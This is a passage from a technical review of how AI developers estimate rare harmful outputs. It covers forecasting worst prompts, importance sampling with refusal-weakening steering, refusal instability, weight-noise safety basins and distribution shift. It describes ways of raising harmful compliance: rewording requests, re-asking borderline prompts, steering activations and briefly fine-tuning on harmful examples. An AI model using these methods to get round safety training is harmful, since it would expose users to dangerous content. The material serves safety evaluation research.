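The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The largest values from many kinds of data tend toward one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail is close to a straight line when plotted this way. They support the assumption by analogy to the steady improvement of language models during training and by the fit to their data, but don't prove that it holds for every model.

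On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 9 to 6, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 460 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a realistic failure from a test in which no prompt came close to causing one. But small measurement errors grow as the line is extended. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁶·⁵, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 2,500.

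### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The method fits a line to the top ten scores. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows results for the probability of the fixed sentence.

| Result | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
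|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 orders of magnitude |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Errors of 1.7 and 2.4 orders of magnitude are factors of about 50 and 250. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. The line tends to forecast too high, which is better for safety because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

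The researchers also forecast the chance that the fixed sentence would appear at least once if the model answered each prompt once:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The chance of producing the sentence at least once can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce it. For example, 300,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the sentence would together have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Estimates from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude with the line and 2.5 with the bell curve.

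A later paper by other researchers, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), reported a less reassuring result. It used real users' prompts that carried a toxicity label and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

They identify two causes. The tail may curve, so the highest scores rise faster than a straight line predicts. The test may also lack a rare type of prompt. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works on the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a million prompts after release would contain about 100. A line fitted to a test without them would describe only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it better could not recover the missing information.

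Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until a small set of prompts predicts its worst results on a larger set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A model could become more predictable by getting worse, so the training ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score. The approach still depends on the training data containing the rare types of prompt.

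### A fixed sentence can miss most of the harm

Even a perfect forecast of the fixed sentence's probability would give only a lower bound on the probability of harm. As Jones and colleagues point out, their measure misses even a sentence that lists the same ingredients in a different order, and real answers vary much more.

In one harmful answer that Angell and colleagues collected, Llama 3.1 8B responded to a question about forged identity documents by offering general information, warning that forgery is illegal and then listing steps. A test based on a short, direct sentence would not count this answer. The answer also begins with "I", as most of the model's refusals do, so a refusal margin that treats "I" as a refusing token would miss it too.

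The likelihood of a fixed harmful sentence could still rank prompts correctly if that sentence made up the same share of the harmful answers to each prompt. But a prompt can change the style of an answer as well as how likely it is to be harmful. Asking for a numbered list, for example, could make harmful answers more likely but the fixed sentence less likely, because the model would write a list instead.

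Jones and colleagues tested their method on sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among up to 10,000. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst later prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

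These errors aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because, with 500 samples per prompt, the smallest nonzero probability the researchers could observe was 0.2%. That left much less room for error than probabilities of one in a billion. The check shows that the line can work for useful content as well as for a fixed sentence, but only for harms common enough to find by sampling. For rarer harms, Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later developed for this purpose.

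### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a model does something rare by studying a copy that does it often. The copy's answers can't simply be counted, because it is more harmful than the original. But the likelihoods show how much more often the copy writes each answer, so the evaluator can correct for the difference:

1. Make a copy of the model that is more likely to answer harmfully.
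2. Sample k answers to the prompt c from the copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer x as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
4. Compute the likelihood of each harmful answer under the original model, p, and under the copy, q.
5. Multiply each h by the importance weight p/q, and average over all k answers.

harm probability ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ [ p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c) ] · h(xᵢ, c)

If the copy writes a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts for one thousandth each time it appears. The estimate is right on average for any copy that can produce every harmful answer the original can, since the q in the sampling cancels the q in the weight:

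Σₓ q(x | c) · [ p(x | c) / q(x | c) ] · h(x, c) = Σₓ p(x | c) · h(x, c)

For example, suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 answers from the copy, the judge marks 200 of them as harmful, and those 200 have an average importance weight of 0.001. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 answers from the original model would most likely include no harmful ones, and collecting 200 harmful answers would take about a million samples.

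The estimate is reliable only if the weights are fairly even. In the example, they add up to 0.2. If one answer had a weight of 0.2 and the other 199 had almost none, the estimate would be the same, but it would have been close to zero if that answer had not been sampled. With a badly chosen copy, most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

It is hard to keep the weights even when answers are long, because each weight is a product over all the tokens in an answer. If the original gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the copy does, a 300-token answer has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The copy therefore has to be harmful enough to produce examples but otherwise as similar to the original as possible.

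Angell and colleagues made their copies with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes, without further training. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful prompts and for 128 harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. Removing part of each activation along that direction makes the model refuse less. They then brought the copy closer to the original in two ways, by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens.

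After the switch, both models give every token the same probability, so only the tokens before the switch affect the weight. This should work well for models whose safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, the pattern Qi and colleagues found. The researchers tried many combinations of steering strength, mixing and switching point on a tenth of the requests, then used the best combination for all the requests.

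### How accurate are the estimates?

In tests on the same 313 requests and five models, importance sampling generally matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer. 500 samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for measuring flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it saved more samples when the behavior was rarer.

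However, the comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because the researchers left out requests that drew no harmful answers in ordinary sampling. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The researchers report harm probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which would take trillions of answers to check by ordinary sampling. That figure could be too low if the copy missed a type of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives.

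Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method independently and found larger errors. They also proposed an alternative, Weighted Ensemble, which samples only from the original model. It starts many answers and pauses them at intervals to sort them into groups, at first by the model's activations and later by a judge's score. It then continues more answers from small groups and fewer from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. If ten partial answers in a promising group each stand for 0.1% of the probability, Weighted Ensemble could replace them with 100 that each stand for 0.01%.

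The table shows the paper's results for three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five runs of 1,024 samples. The last column, calculated from the harm probabilities, is not in the paper.

| Type of request | Harm probability (10,000 samples) | Error, importance sampling | Error, Weighted Ensemble | Typical error, ordinary sampling (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
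| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Weighted Ensemble was more accurate than importance sampling on all three requests. But these harms are common enough that ordinary sampling should do about as well or better, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very rare harms that both methods are meant for. Three requests are also too few to overturn the results on 313 requests, though they do show that the efficiency gains from importance sampling aren't guaranteed for every prompt.

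Liu and colleagues also found that reusing importance samples can give poor estimates when the definition of harm broadens. They estimated the probability that a tiny model that writes children's stories would produce a very toxic one, then lowered the classifier's threshold so that milder stories counted too. At the lowest threshold, the estimate from the reused samples was 58% too low because the copy had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Weighted Ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A company that broadens its safety policy may therefore need a new copy and new samples, even if it has saved the old answers.

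### Harmless rewordings can change the result

Because their estimates needed less compute, Angell and colleagues could study how much a request's wording affects the probability of harm. They asked Grok 3 to reword each harmful request 25 times without attempting a jailbreak. Grok declined four requests related to biological threats, leaving 309. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for every version.

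Some rewordings raised the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the estimates for one request about spreading hostility toward foreigners and for its most harmful rewording.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, so the researchers checked it with ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the most harmful rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B.

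Not every rewording kept the full meaning. In one, a customer who wanted to trick a shop into giving a refund no longer mentioned the trick, which makes the request easier to answer in good faith. But most of the published examples are close paraphrases, so a low harm probability for one wording is weak evidence about how the model will respond to the next user who wants the same thing but words the request differently.

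Angell and colleagues suggest measuring many prompts and calculating the chance that at least one of n new ones will have a harm probability above some level τ:

1 − (share of prompts at or below τ)ⁿ

If 1% of prompts are above τ, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new prompts will be too. The researchers estimated the shares above τ from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the results for the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request on both sides. The formula gives zero whenever no measured prompt is above τ, however large n is, so it can't replace the extrapolation used by Jones and colleagues. But that extrapolation could use harm probabilities estimated by importance sampling instead of the probability of a fixed sentence.

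### Rare events with and without a judge

A computer can check for some rare events exactly, without a judge. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice, a problem they call low-probability estimation. They used models with only one to four layers, so they could run each one about 4 billion times to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

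One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that make the model produce the token and corrects for how unlikely those prompts are. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and extends it to values that never occurred in the sample. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding a prompt that produces the token, which may be practically impossible for some models.

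Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled prompts triggered them. They also found that the best method depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method tends to overestimate, so it is a better choice when missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

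Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic target, since a developer could just block it. For a more complex event, such as writing code with bugs, they suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code has any, which would again require a judge model.

The same tradeoff appears in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long answers. The method works without access to the tested model's probabilities, and it needs no judge because a program can count tokens. Harmful advice is harder for a program to recognize. The researchers generated their prompts from random points in another model's representation of tokens, and they warn that the results don't show how often real users get extremely long answers.

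In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. If each answer is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the first L answers are all safe is (1 − p)ᴸ. At p = 0.001, that chance stays above 90% for up to 105 answers. Their method predicts such a number of answers for a new prompt without sampling any answers to it, and doesn't require the answers to be independent.

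The predictor was trained and tested on about 30 million text completions, which Llama 3.2 1B generated and a toxicity classifier labeled. The predictions came close to the target of being correct for 90% of prompts. That target is an average over all prompts, so predictions for the riskiest prompts could be wrong more often. Meeting it on new prompts also depends on those prompts resembling the old ones and on the classifier's labels being correct. The trained predictor needs no labels for a new prompt, but only because the classifier has already labeled millions of completions.

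Importance sampling also reduces the number of judgments needed but does not eliminate them. A 10- to 20-fold reduction still leaves between about 157,000 and 313,000 of the 3.13 million judgments per model. The method requires the model's weights to build the copy and compute the likelihoods. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations but have not tested either extension.

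With fewer judgments, each mistake also changes the estimate more. In the earlier example, 200 harmful answers with an average weight of 0.001 gave an estimate of 2 in 10,000. Importance weights average about 1 over all samples, so the 800 harmless answers would have an average weight of about 1.25. If the judge mistook one typical harmless answer for a harmful one, the estimate would rise to about 14.5 in 10,000, roughly seven times the correct figure.

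## Does steadiness under small changes predict safety?

Steadiness shows how little a model's answers change, but not whether they are safe. Evaluators measure it by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a prompt, using a different random seed or temperature, or adding noise to the input or the model's weights. Recent studies found that many refusals are unsteady, but in one comparison of four models, the steadiest model also refused least often. Steadiness scores are better for finding prompts where a model's answers vary, because extra samples and labels are most useful there.

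### Three measures of steadiness

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model's decision changes at least once:

flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if the runs of prompt i led to different decisions, and 0 if they all led to the same one. A person or a judge model has to sort the answers into refusals and compliance, so the flip rate usually isn't label-free. It also rises with the number of runs per prompt. A prompt that the model refuses 98% of the time has about a 10% chance of flipping in five runs and 33% in 20.

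The variance of refusal probability compares m versions of the same prompt. If rⱼ is the probability of refusing version j and r̄ is the average, then

V = (1/m) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)²

Evaluators can approximate rⱼ by adding up the probabilities of refusing tokens at the start of the answer, without sampling any answers. But V ignores the randomness within each version. A model that refuses every version with a probability of 0.5 has a variance of 0, even though half its answers comply. The two sources of variation add up to the total:

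r̄(1 − r̄) = V + (1/m) Σⱼ rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meanings of answers rather than their wording. An evaluator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g), summed over the groups g

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Ten refusals in different words form one group and give an entropy of 0. Five refusals, three sets of instructions and two vague warnings give about 1.03. Another model usually does the grouping, but it only has to recognize similar meanings, not harm.

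### Steady answers can be harmful

Suppose a model receives ten rewordings of one harmful request, and for each wording it either always refuses or always complies. The table shows four possible results, treating all refusals as one meaning and all harmful answers as another.

| | Steady | Unsteady |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly refuses | Refuses 10 of 10; V = 0; entropy = 0 | Refuses 7 of 10; V = 0.21; entropy = 0.61 |
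| Mostly complies | Refuses 0 of 10; V = 0; entropy = 0 | Refuses 3 of 10; V = 0.21; entropy = 0.61 |

The scores in each column are identical because swapping refusals and compliance changes none of the three measures. A model that always complies is perfectly steady. To turn steadiness into a safety score, an evaluator has to specify which answer is safe, which depends on the prompt. For example, *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) studies contradictory refusals of harmless prompts, where the right answer is to comply.

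Researchers have produced models that are both steady and unsafe. *HarmRLVR* (2025) trained a model to comply with harmful requests and then added random noise to its weights. The attack success rate stayed high at almost all noise levels, whereas the original model's rate without noise was 2.5%.

Training a model to be steadier can have the same problem. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven methods that encourage similar answers to related prompts or across repeated samples. They used 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, and the results varied widely. These results are consistent with the limits of Shen and colleagues' entropy reward, which needs a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Irpan, Turner and colleagues evaluated consistency training by measuring both how often attacks succeeded and how often the model answered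 harmless prompts. One of their methods, which trains on internal activations, rarely made models more likely to refuse harmless prompts, which measuring steadiness alone could not have shown.

### Refusals flip between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

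| Model | Prompts that flipped, all 20 runs | Flipped at temperature 0 | Flipped at temperature 1 | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

Qwen3 had the highest flip rate of the four models, so ranking them by steadiness would have put it last, even though it refused most. Gemma had the lowest flip rate and refused least. About 7% of Gemma's answers complied fully, compared with about 1% of Qwen3's. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

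Within each model, decisions were less stable on prompts that drew more compliance, with correlations of −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen concludes that models' decisions vary more on borderline requests. But part of the correlation follows from Larsen's measure of stability, which is the share of runs that agree with the most common decision. If a model usually refuses a prompt, each answer that complies raises compliance and lowers this share.

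Some flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, but the judge still assigned mixed labels to nine of those sets. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% instead of 27.3%. The definition of a decision affects the flip rate even more. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as full compliance reduced it to 17.8%. Safety classifiers can also be sensitive to wording. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) tested five production classifiers and found that their default thresholds reject rewordings of harmless prompts.

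### Consistent answers defeat semantic entropy

Researchers developed semantic entropy to detect made-up statements, which tend to change when a model answers the same question again. Jailbreaks might produce similar variation if safety training favors a refusal while the prompt favors compliance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test of this idea that AI agents designed, ran and wrote up almost entirely by themselves.

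In tests of Llama and Qwen models on two sets of harmful prompts, semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the prompts, and simpler measures of variation did better. Well-aligned models gave nearly the same refusal every time, which accounted for 73% to 97% of the misses.

The tests labeled prompts rather than answers as harmful, so a harmful prompt that drew five clear refusals counted as a miss even though the model had responded safely. The high miss rates show that semantic entropy is a poor filter for harmful prompts, but they don't show how often it misses successful jailbreaks. Still, a jailbreak that reliably draws the same instructions would also have an entropy near 0. The results also depended heavily on the settings, and one reviewer noted that the agents' version of semantic entropy differs from the standard one.

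Adding information about safety can make a detector much better. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations before it answers, using entropy scores that also took safety into account as targets. On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.989. Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025), in *NegBLEURT Forest*, also use inconsistency to detect jailbreaks, but they compare the model's answers with expected safe behavior. Neither result supports using semantic entropy without a definition of the safe answer.

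### Noise in the input

Input noise, such as typos and swapped words, can affect a model's confidence and its writing differently. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on ordinary text from Wikipedia. When 30% of the tokens or words were replaced at random, GPT-2's output changed by almost the same amount (0.577 for tokens and 0.569 for words, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the average negative log-likelihood was 8.57 with replaced tokens and 7.38 with replaced words, so perplexity was about 3.3 times as high with replaced tokens.

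The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the researchers raised the share of randomly replaced characters from 30% to 50%, the output changed more, but the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.21 to 6.73. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a small change in likelihood means a small change in behavior, although the experiment didn't test safety.

### How wide is a model's safe region?

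Noise in the weights tests whether a model stays safe when the model itself changes. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, chose a random direction d in the space of all weights θ and measured the attack success rate as they moved along it:

S(α) = attack success rate of the model with weights θ + α·d

They scaled d to the size of each layer's weights, so α = 0.5 means noise half as large as the weights themselves. In four open models, the attack success rate stayed low up to a certain amount of noise and then jumped. Peng and colleagues called the safe region a safety basin and summarized it in a score called VISAGE:

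VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], for α between −0.5 and 0.5

The VISAGE score is an average over three random directions. A higher score means the model refuses more often across the tested range of noise. S counts refusals by searching for keywords, so VISAGE has a definition of a safe answer built in. The keyword search also wrongly counted a refusal when a base model repeated the safety instructions in its system prompt.

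Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE as a way to predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning, but they tested this on only two models. Llama 2 7B scored 85.3 and Vicuna 7B scored 73.3. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 0.2% to 85.2% and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89.2%. Llama 2, with the higher VISAGE score, remained slightly safer, but both models lost most of their safety. Ranking the models by their attack success rates before fine-tuning would have predicted the same order.

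The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt lowered one Mistral model's VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8, a much larger difference than the one between Llama 2 and Vicuna.

Later work explains why random noise is a weak test of whether safety will survive fine-tuning. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety of Qwen2.5 7B unchanged at a small noise level. But even a small move in the worst direction they found destroyed the model's abilities. Only ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples also moved the model in a direction along which safety collapsed quickly, while math and coding performance held up.

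*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference geometrically. Suppose safety depends mainly on d directions in a space of n weights. On average, only d/n of a random step's squared length lies in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 7 million. Adding random noise therefore barely tests the changes that most affect safety.

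Fine-tuning doesn't change a model at random. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training that starts almost entirely outside the sensitive directions will still curve into them. In that case, the loss of safety early in training grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time makes it about 16 times as large. The proof relies on idealized assumptions, including that the original model already matches the desired answers perfectly.

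They also tested a score that measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights in sensitive directions, which they identified from 100 safe answers. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. The separation was less clear with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

A model might look steady when noise is added to its weights but not when it is added to its activations. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that pushing a model's internal activations in a random direction could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

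Likelihoods change more gradually than behavior. Chen and colleagues found sharp-edged basins when they scored generated answers as right or wrong, but smooth curves when they used likelihood-based tests. Inside a basin, a model's confidence can change without affecting its answers. The variance of refusal probability might therefore rise before any refusal turns into compliance. Researchers would still have to check this measure against judged answers, as with the likelihood shifts after fine-tuning.

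### Fine-tuning the same model again

Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings can differ in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general-purpose datasets. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. With some additional runs, they had 150 models. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests and used a judge model to check whether it had fulfilled them.

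In the most extreme case, the share of requests Llama fulfilled varied from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 requests, depending only on the training seed and the randomness of its answers. A developer who tried a new safety method once and saw the rate fall from 82% to 73% could easily mistake luck for an improvement. But fine-tuning on either dataset made both models substantially more harmful with every seed.

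Results also varied across repeated tests of a single model, generally more so after fine-tuning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. *SafetyRepro* found that other test settings, such as the prompt template and scoring rule, can reverse which of two models looks better on five widely used benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs.

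Measuring the steadiness of one finished model would not reveal the variation between training runs. Each run might produce a model that gives the same answers every time but differs from the models produced by other runs. Evaluators who want to know whether a training method is safe need to test several models trained with different seeds.

### Finding prompts near the boundary

Steadiness scores are most useful for deciding where to spend samples and labels. If a model refuses a prompt with probability r, the typical error in estimating r from N independent answers is

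√( r(1 − r) / N )

Reducing this error to 5 percentage points takes 100 answers when r is 0.5, but only about 8 when r is 0.98. Giving every prompt the same number of samples therefore wastes many on prompts the model almost always refuses.

In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common decision among all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Using three answers raised this to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. The additional answers could improve agreement on only 32% of the prompts, because the other 68% never flipped in 20 runs.

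The unstable prompts, those on which fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, were concentrated in certain subjects. They included 89% of the 112 requests about copyright but none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent where the definition of harm is unclear. Human labels are especially useful in such cases, because the evaluator may first have to decide whether reproducing a copyrighted passage counts as harm.

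Attackers can also exploit prompts near the boundary by asking again. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once, Larsen estimated that an attacker would typically need two attempts. This estimate leaves out most prompts with a low chance of compliance, because 20 runs would rarely have produced full compliance even once.

An evaluator could start by sampling a few answers to every prompt and labeling at least one of them, even when they all agree. Otherwise, the evaluator would miss prompts with which the model always complies. The evaluator could then use the remaining samples and labels on the prompts where the answers differed. If a prompt produces harmful answers only very rarely, 20 runs would almost always all be refusals, so finding these harms would still require the sampling methods that Angell and colleagues used.

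## How do these scores fail when prompts or models change?

A label-free score is reliable only to the extent that a model's probabilities are related to harm. A new language, a new kind of harm or a new training method can break that relationship, and the failure can't be detected from the score alone. A short proof shows that no choice of score can avoid this problem entirely.

### Why no label-free score works everywhere

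Let C be the test prompts, p the model's probabilities, and r everything else the evaluator fixes in advance, such as refusal words and reference answers. Any label-free score is a function of these three:

S = f(C, p, r)

The true harm probability, averaged over n prompts, also depends on the harm labels h:

H = (1/n) Σ_c Σₓ p(x | c) · h(x, c)

Take two settings with the same C, p and r but different facts about harm, h₁ and h₂. S is the same in both settings because h doesn't enter it. If the true values H₁ and H₂ differ, S can equal at most one of them. The errors also have a minimum size, since

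|H₁ − H₂| ≤ |S − H₁| + |S − H₂|

and so at least one of the two errors is half the gap or more.

Suppose a model recommends a cough syrup in 80% of its answers to parents, and a regulator then finds that the syrup is contaminated. The harm probability rises from 0 to 0.8, although neither the prompts nor the model has changed. Any score that stays the same must be wrong by at least 0.4 either before or after the discovery. Rankings can fail in the same way. If a second model recommends a different brand, which model is safer depends on which brand is contaminated.

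An evaluator could add the syrup to a list of harmful reference answers, but a person would then be supplying new information about harm. Label-free scores can still be useful, but the proof implies that each one relies on an assumption about how probabilities relate to harm, and that the probabilities alone can't confirm this assumption.

### What has to stay the same

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a similar result for classifiers. They assumed that an evaluator knows everything about an old setting, including the labels, and everything about the new one except the labels. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy in the new setting can be determined only if further assumptions leave exactly one possibility for p(label | input) there. They discuss two common assumptions that are strong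 enough:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes, but p(label | input) doesn't, and the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones.
- **Label shift:** the proportions of the labels change, but p(input | label) doesn't.

The two can give very different estimates from the same data. Suppose 20% of a model's answers were harmful in an old, labeled test. A likelihood score flagged 80% of the harmful answers and 10% of the safe ones, so it flagged 24% of all answers. On new, unlabeled prompts, it flags 45% of answers.

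Under covariate shift, flagged answers are still harmful two thirds of the time and unflagged ones about 5% of the time, so the new harm rate is about 33%. Under label shift, the score still catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, which gives

harm rate = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%

The unlabeled data alone can't establish which figure is right. Covariate shift is plausible if users have only changed topics, and label shift is plausible if more of them are making harmful requests. A new jailbreak may fit neither assumption, because it can produce harmful answers whose probabilities differ from those of earlier harmful answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly warns that methods for correcting a judge model's errors become biased when the true proportion of good answers changes, if they assume that a given verdict is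 right equally often in both settings.

Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It picks a confidence cutoff on labeled data so that the share of cases below the cutoff equals the error rate. The share of new cases below the same cutoff is the estimated error rate on the new data. In tests on image and text classification, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues stress that this method, like every other, must fail under some shifts.

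Some changes don't show up in the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies shifts in variables that a language model can't capture from text. For safety, one such variable might be whether the person asking about a lethal dose is a nurse. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random errors corrupt the labels but the distribution of inputs stays the same. An evaluator can't detect this from unlabeled data, but needs to estimate only one number, the new error rate. About 100 new labels would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points.

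### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that image models can fail badly at assigning low likelihood to unfamiliar data, so evaluators can't rely on low likelihood as a sign that a score has left the range where they tested it. The researchers trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of subjects such as dogs and trucks, and computed the likelihood of photographs of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood.

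| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| House numbers, never seen | 2.389 |

After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, the model gave house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher on average than held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, summed over the 3,072 dimensions of each image. PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, also gave house numbers higher likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than house numbers.

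*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, a follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), attributes this to the difference between likely and typical data. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads. But all heads comes up only once in about 38,000 attempts, because so many sequences have roughly 90 heads. The follow-up therefore tests whether likelihoods are unusually high as well as unusually low, and this detected unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases.

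According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem is especially common when the new data is "simpler" than the training data. Similarly, a repetitive sentence is easy to predict even if it's nonsense, and perplexity also depends on how often similar wording occurred in training. Low perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a safety score still applies.

### Unsupervised detection on new harmless data

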